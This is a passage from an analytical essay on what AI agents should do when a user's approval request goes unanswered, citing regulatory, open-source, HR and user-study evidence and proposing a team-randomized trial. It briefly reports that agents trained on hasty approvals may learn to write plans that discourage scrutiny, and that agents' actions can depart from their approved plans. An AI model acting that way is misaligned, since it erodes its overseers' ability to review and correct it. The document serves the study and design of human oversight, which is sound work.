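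Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, studied whether these targets affected safety, using approval times for all the new active substances that the agency reviewed between 1950 and 2004 (Harvard Magazine, *Prescription for Error?*, 2008). After the targets came in, approvals clustered just before the deadline. Drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were four to five times as likely as drugs approved at other times to need a serious safety warning or be withdrawn later (Relias Media, *News Briefs*). The drugs approved just before a deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, which increased the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

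The study found that drugs approved after the deadline were safer. This counts against a plausible alternative explanation, that difficult drugs take longer to review and are also more dangerous, because the later drugs should then have been at least as risky. They may have benefited from the extra time, or the agency may have missed the deadline because it had demanded better evidence. The estimates are also imprecise because serious safety problems are rare. For withdrawals, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 1.3 to about 28.

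Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reported that the FDA disputed the findings and was preparing a rebuttal. In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other colleagues found the same pattern, along with signs that deadlines cut short discussion late in a review. The evidence is observational, but it gives good reason to consider the deadline separately from the default. If an agent cancels its task after five minutes without an answer, the user may approve in the last few seconds to save the work.

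### Approval by silence in Europe

Several European countries treat an authority's silence as approval to make officials decide faster. Under Article 13 of the EU's Services Directive (2006), authorities must publish a time limit for deciding on a business's application to provide a service. If they miss it, the application is treated as approved. Governments may set a different rule when the public interest or the interests of third parties justify it.

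France went further with a 2013 law. Silence from a French authority traditionally meant refusal, but two months of silence now generally means acceptance. The law excludes requests for money and cases where automatic acceptance would threaten public order or national security, and the government added many more exceptions by decree. French citizens therefore have to check what silence means for each procedure. An agent with different timeout defaults for different actions could confuse its users in the same way unless each request states what will happen if they don't answer.

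Germany has a similar rule for public health insurance. An insurer must normally decide within three weeks whether to pay for a treatment, or within five if it needs an expert opinion. If it misses the deadline without giving a good reason, the treatment counts as approved. In 2020 the Federal Social Court narrowed this rule. Patients may obtain the treatment themselves and claim the money back, but the insurer can still decide on the application afterwards, and a refusal ends the right to further treatment at the insurer's expense. The patient therefore has provisional permission, which a late refusal can revoke. The equivalent for an AI agent would be to start work that the user can still undo, such as preparing changes on a separate copy of a project.

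Officials could react to these laws in at least three ways. They could answer more applications, refuse more just before the deadline to avoid an automatic approval, or let the deadline pass so that nobody has to sign a decision. The third reaction would resemble that of the players who let a timer run out to avoid punishment. No study appears to have measured all three before and after such a law. Such a study would need to count answers, refusals and silent approvals separately, because if researchers measured only how quickly officials responded, a law that merely produced hasty refusals would look like a success.

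### Lazy consensus and access reviews

The Apache Software Foundation supports hundreds of open-source projects and relies on volunteers who may not read their email for days. Its projects often use *lazy consensus*, in which a contributor announces a proposal and goes ahead if nobody objects within a set period, usually 72 hours. Many projects apply the same principle to code, letting established contributors add changes that others review afterwards. A single qualified member can block a change but has to give a technical reason.

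Apache doesn't use lazy consensus to release new versions of a program. At least three members of the project's management committee have to vote for a release, and votes in favour must outnumber votes against. Other contributors can easily reverse a change to the shared code, while a release goes out to users who may install it immediately. American drug law makes the same distinction between trials and sales.

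In *Open Source Software Peer Review Practices*, Rigby, German and Storey (2008) used email archives and code records to compare reviews done before code was added to Apache's web server project with reviews done afterward. They concluded that the project's reviews were efficient and effective, and attributed this to frequent reviews of small, self-contained changes by a small group of experts who chose what to review. The comparison can't show which order is safer, because only trusted contributors could add code without prior review, while newcomers always had to wait for someone else to accept their changes.

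An AI agent resembles the newcomer in some ways and the trusted contributor in others. It may know the code well, but it can produce changes much faster than a volunteer, and its user may be the only reviewer. Lazy consensus works partly because many people see each proposal, so one absent reviewer matters little. If each of ten developers has an independent 30 per cent chance of reading a proposal in time, the chance that at least one of them reads it is about 97 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single reviewer.

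Microsoft's Entra access reviews come closest to a configurable timeout default. Companies use Entra to control which employees and guests can open their applications and files, and it periodically prompts a manager or another reviewer to confirm whether each person still needs access. The administrator who sets up the review chooses what happens if the reviewer doesn't respond. Entra can leave the person's access unchanged, approve it, remove it or follow an automatic recommendation, which typically depends on whether the person has signed in during the past 30 days.

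The first two options proceed, since the person keeps their access. Removing access is safer if the person has left the company, but it can stop people from working. Microsoft warns administrators that everyone could lose access to a resource if the reviewers don't respond and Entra applies the results automatically. The recommendation makes the result of silence depend on the case. Someone who hasn't signed in for months loses little if the removal is a mistake. But the method can fail badly, since an intruder who uses a stolen account every day looks like someone who needs it.

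Microsoft apparently hasn't published figures on how often reviewers respond under each option. Such figures would be useful because the reviewers, requests and software are otherwise similar. A company could assign the options at random to low-risk applications and compare how often reviewers responded, how many unnecessary permissions they removed and how many people lost access they needed.

### Who pays for the delay

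When the EPA delays a chemical, the delay mainly hurts the company that wants to sell it, while the official has other files to work on. The company can complain or sue, but it can't make the decision itself. The EPA case therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the theory of penalty defaults, which predicts that halting makes people respond.

A programmer who approves their own agent's requests is waiting for the result and can end the delay with one click. The EPA's experience is more relevant when an agent's requests go to somebody else, such as a security team or a bookkeeper whose approval the rest of the company needs. Halting on silence could then create a long queue without getting more answers. A company could reduce this risk by giving the approver enough time for the work and sending unanswered requests to a deputy.

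The EPA receives about 500 submissions a year and has weeks or months to review each, while an agent's user may see hundreds of requests in a day and have a minute to answer. EPA specialists can also do much more than a user answering a short prompt, such as estimating exposure, asking for tests or restricting how a company uses a chemical. If they can't keep up with 500 submissions a year, a single user probably can't review hundreds of requests a day carefully, whether silence counts as approval or refusal.

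Applicants can also challenge a regulator's decisions. In fiscal 2024 the EPA issued ten orders that barred chemicals outright or until the company had done more testing, and in March 2024 a federal appeals court struck down nine of them. The threat of a lawsuit gives officials a reason to document their refusals and avoid careless ones. An agent can't sue, and a user who rejects its request rarely has to explain why. It is therefore easier for a user to wrongly refuse an agent than for a regulator to wrongly refuse a company, and the mistake is less likely to be discovered.

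## Which designs make people decide instead of leaving it to the default?

Changing what silence means, as Congress did for new chemicals, doesn't necessarily make people decide more often. A designer can also try to get more or better answers, so that fewer cases are left to the default. The most direct method is *active choice*, in which nothing is preselected and the person must state a decision.

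### A form that everyone had to return

The best evidence on active choice comes from an administrative accident at a large American financial company. Until November 1997, the company required new employees to hand in a form within 30 days saying whether they wanted to join its 401(k) retirement plan. It then switched to an ordinary opt-in system, in which employees called a telephone number if they wanted to enrol. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (Carroll, Choi and colleagues, 2009) compared about 2,200 people hired in the first seven months of 1997 with about 2,300 hired in the same months of 1998.

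After three months, 69 per cent of the employees who had to choose were enrolled, compared with 41 per cent under opt-in. The opt-in group took 30 months to reach the same level. The gap was 17 percentage points after two years and 5 points after three and a half years, so requiring a choice mostly brought forward a decision that many people would have made later.

The savings rates that employees chose on the form were similar, on average, to those that opt-in employees had reached after 30 months. They also varied slightly less among people of similar age, sex, marital status and pay, which is some evidence that the deadline didn't make people choose carelessly.

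The company changed other features of the plan at the same time. Most of these changes made joining more attractive, so they probably reduced the gap. The data also can't separate the effect of requiring an answer from the effect of using paper.

### When a forced choice beats a default

Carroll and colleagues also modeled when a planner should force a choice. The effort of choosing, c, varies randomly from period to period because some weeks are busier than others. Someone who chooses spends the effort c once, while someone who stays at the default loses L = κ(s − d)² that period and faces the same decision in the next. Here s is the person's best savings rate, d is the default rate and κ sets the scale of the loss.

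Waiting for a quiet week can be sensible, but a present-biased person waits too long. If c* is the greatest effort the person is willing to make, the expected total loss φ satisfies

φ = E(c | c < c*) × P(c < c*) + (L + φ) × P(c > c*).

The first term covers the weeks when the person acts, and the second covers the weeks when they wait. The expected loss under a forced choice is the average of c.

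Suppose choosing takes between 30 and 90 minutes, with every value equally likely, and a person loses the equivalent of 12 minutes for each week at the wrong default. A forced choice takes 60 minutes on average. A person without present bias does slightly better if left alone, losing about 56 minutes, because they can wait for a convenient week. A person who gives future losses half the weight of present ones loses about 76 minutes if left alone, and would be better off with the forced choice.

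In the model, forcing a choice is better than setting a default when people procrastinate a lot and their best options differ too widely for one default to suit most of them. A default is better when most people want the same thing, or when whoever sets it knows more than they do.

A default suits routine approval requests fairly well. If 98 per cent of them are harmless, nearly all have the same right answer, and the developer who classified a command may understand it better than the user does. Forcing a choice makes more sense when the answer depends on something only the user knows, such as which customers should receive an email.

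### When nobody is there to choose

About 5 per cent of new employees never returned the compulsory form, so the company still needed a default. It treated them as having declined, although it didn't publicise this rule. The other 95 per cent answered partly because the form came in a packet with legally required forms, and because staff reminded people who were late.

An agent can't make a sleeping user answer. If a dialog has no preselected answer and no timer, the agent keeps waiting, so it still halts by default. Requiring an active choice can change how people answer once they see the request, but the system still needs a rule for requests nobody sees.

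One solution is for the agent's software to require users to choose, when they start a task, whether an unanswered request should proceed, be cancelled or wait. The user, rather than the vendor, would then decide what happens. Administrators make a similar choice when they set up an Entra access review.

People may still avoid committing themselves. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which exceeded the user's request. One group set rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something.

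This group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which postponed the decision. It blocked about 40 per cent of the actions that went too far, 20 percentage points less than a group that approved each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8 to 32). Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, people had approved 133 when asked. The groups' interfaces differed in several ways, so it is unclear what caused the gap. A question about the timeout default would at least be harder to avoid answering, since "ask me" doesn't specify what an agent should do when the user is away.

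### One decision on a plan

An agent can also ask less often. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes *plan-level approval*, in which a person makes one decision about a whole plan instead of answering a prompt at every step. Devin, a commercial programming agent, asks for approval of its plan and later of the finished code changes. Users can accept or reject the plan and attach comments to it.

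Asking for a single approval at the start of a task makes a missed request less likely, because the user has usually just given the agent the task and is still at the screen. Suppose a task needs ten approvals, the agent halts on silence, and the user has an independent 90 per cent chance of answering each request in time. The task will finish without a timeout about 35 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent if it needs a single approval. The advantage is smaller in practice, since someone who misses one request because of a meeting will probably miss the next few.

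Claude Code users reject 39 per cent of plans, which suggests that people do engage with them. However, the agent's actions may differ from its plan. Approving a plan to "remove the old test data" doesn't settle which database the agent will open. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do.

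With plan approval, the system still has to check that each step stays within the plan, perhaps with a classifier like the one in auto mode, and send a new request when a step doesn't. That request may arrive hours later, when the user has left. Plan approval reduces the number of requests that can time out, but the remaining ones are likely to be about unexpected steps.

### Asking for a reason

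Requiring a reason for an approval could make people think before they click. Mitchell and colleagues propose two versions. A *reasoning probe* is a question shown before a high-stakes decision, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" With *pre-commitment*, the person records their own view before seeing what the agent recommends, so that the recommendation can't anchor it. Their position paper draws on earlier research but doesn't test the proposals on agents' requests.

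Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people who used an AI system for writing tasks. The system produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions. Another considered how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

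The questions about assumptions reduced *overreliance* (accepting AI output that the person should have questioned) the most, and they didn't increase mental effort. Combining both kinds of question may not have helped and may even have done harm. Participants thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, though, so a developer who chose prompts by user ratings could pick the less effective kind. Participants were all present to answer and worked on drafts they could revise, so the questions could have a quite different effect when someone is asked to approve a risky command.

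Requiring users to give a reason for their decision makes sense mainly when silence halts the action. If silence lets the action proceed, a user who wants that outcome can avoid giving a reason by not responding. Requiring reasons only for refusals would make it harder to veto the action.

Even there, some people will let a request expire to avoid writing an explanation. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, suppose the requirement lowers the response rate from 0.6 to 0.5 but raises the catch rate from 0.136 to 0.3. The number of harmful actions that run falls from 10.4 to 7, but halting on silence blocks 98 more harmless ones, about 29 for each harmful action prevented. That could be worthwhile for deleting data, but it wouldn't be for renaming files.

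### Saying what silence will do

A request can also state the default, for example "If you don't answer by 15:00, the agent will send this email." Users can treat silence as an answer only if they know what it will do. Disclosure might also weaken the default effect, as the philosopher Luc Bovens suggested in 2009 when he wrote that nudges "work best in the dark".

Most of the evidence suggests that telling people about a default doesn't weaken its effect. Bruns, Fillon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing transparent and covert nudges*, pooled 117 comparisons between disclosed and undisclosed nudges, 88 per cent of which involved defaults. Disclosure didn't reduce the effect on behaviour, and on average people followed disclosed nudges more. Lemken (2021), in *Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges*, reviewed 61 studies and also concluded that disclosed defaults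 work about as well as undisclosed ones.

Nearly all the experiments that Bruns and colleagues pooled took place online or in a laboratory, and a few research teams produced most of them. Only some included a group without a nudge, which is necessary to measure the default effect itself. In those experiments, disclosure had no significant effect, but there were too few of them to rule one out. The participants also had the choice in front of them, unlike a user who never opens the notification.

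Developers can therefore disclose a default without much risk of weakening it, but disclosure is unlikely to make people decide. Under proceed-by-default, a clear notice may reduce the response rate, because people who are content with the action learn that they don't need to reply. The system can distinguish their silence from a missed request only if it records whether it displayed the notice.

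### Separate records for approved, refused and expired

An agent's log should record approved, refused and expired requests separately, and note what the agent did after a request expired. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that major agent platforms are converging on systems in which an agent resumes only after an explicit, recorded decision. A platform that proceeds on silence has no such decision to record when nobody answers, and its developers may be tempted to log the action as approved because it went ahead.

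The table shows how misleading that can be. In this hypothetical company, an agent makes 1,000 requests a month and proceeds on silence.

| Month | Approved | Refused | Expired, action ran | "Approved" if merged | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 680 | 20 | 300 | 980 (98.0%) | 70% |
| June | 185 | 15 | 800 | 985 (98.5%) | 20% |

A manager who sees only the merged figure will think nothing has changed, although people have stopped answering most requests. Separate records also show that refusals rose from 3 to 7.5 per cent of answers, which may mean people are now reading only the requests that worry them.

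Systems that halt on silence can produce the opposite error. If the company used one and counted expired requests as refusals, June would show 815 refusals, and reviewers would seem strict when they were actually leaving requests unanswered.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat hasty approvals as evidence of success and train on them, agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that discourage scrutiny. Recording silence as approval would make this worse, because the agent would get credit for requests nobody read.

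A company can review a random sample of the actions its AI agent took after approval requests went unanswered. If the agent took 800 such actions in June and eight were harmful, a reviewer who examined 80 would have about a 43 per cent chance of finding none of the eight. If a sample of 80 contains no harmful actions, the harmful share of all such actions could still be nearly 4 per cent. The reviewer should therefore combine results over several months and sample hard-to-reverse actions more heavily.

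Actions that people explicitly approved are also worth sampling. If these are harmful as often as actions that went ahead without an answer, the approval step may not be screening out much harm, although people may also have answered the riskier requests. The reviewer should be someone who didn't handle the original requests and doesn't benefit from a favorable finding. An audit can't prevent the first mistake, but it can help the company decide whether to keep the rule.

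### An experiment that would compare the rules

A company that already uses agents could test timeout defaults. Suppose it has 60 teams of eight people and randomly assigns 20 teams to each of three rules for unanswered requests: proceed, cancel or wait. Randomizing by team makes sense because colleagues work on the same projects and may answer each other's requests. The proceed and cancel rules would use the same time limit, perhaps an hour, and the trial would run for five months so that habits had time to form.

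The trial should cover only actions the company can reverse. Anything more dangerous would need explicit approval in every team. To measure the catch rate, the researchers would plant test requests for actions that are plainly wrong but within the trial's scope, such as overwriting a colleague's draft. The software would recognise these requests and never carry them out. Mitchell and colleagues call such planted errors *canaries* and cite research on airport baggage screening, which tests officers with artificial images of threats.

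Ten tests over five months would make up 0.5 per cent of the requests sent to someone who receives 20 a day. Participants should know that tests will occur but not when. The wording and layout of the requests would have to be the same in every team, apart from a line stating what happens if nobody answers. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* similarly compared two displays that differed only in how they organised the same facts.

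The researchers would measure five things:

- **Response rate:** measured after one hour in every team. Requests in waiting teams stay open and would otherwise have more time to collect answers.
- **Catch rate:** measured on the planted requests alone.
- **Delay:** the working time lost to halted tasks, including the time needed to restart cancelled ones.
- **Setting changes:** how often people switch off prompts, write allow-rules or ask for a different timeout default.
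- **Felt responsibility:** how responsible people say they would feel if particular actions went wrong, including actions that ran or stopped because nobody answered.

Teams that change their settings should stay in their original group for the analysis. Otherwise the people most annoyed by halting would drop out of the halting results, and halting would look better than it is. If a planted request gets through because someone has switched off the prompts, it should count as a harmful action that ran.

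With 1,600 planted requests per rule, the trial could probably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points in response rate, or a rise in catch rate from 14 to about 23 per cent. This assumes that 60 per cent of requests get an answer and that results within a team are weakly correlated (0.05). Detecting smaller differences would require more teams, since sending more planted requests to the same people adds little information and makes the requests easier to spot.

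By the same arithmetic as before, halting teams that answer 90 per cent of requests and catch 13.6 per cent of the harmful ones they answer stop about 22 per cent of harmful actions. Proceeding teams that answer 60 per cent would need to catch 37 per cent to match them. If they did, proceeding would be better for the actions in the trial, because it would give the same protection with less delay. Proceeding could also be better with somewhat weaker protection, if repairing the additional mistakes took less time than halting wasted.

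Cancelling would be the best choice if its deadline led to more answers within the hour than waiting did, without lowering the catch rate or causing many tasks to be restarted. A burst of approvals in the last few minutes, with few planted requests caught among them, would suggest that people were approving just to save their work. Waiting would be better if many useful answers arrived after the first hour and the delayed actions were still appropriate by then.

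If response and catch rates were similar under all three rules, the choice would depend on the mechanical effect and on how much delays and mistakes cost the company. If teams whose AI halts on silence started well but had switched off most of their prompts by the fifth month, the company would do better to reduce the number of approval requests before changing what happens when one goes unanswered.
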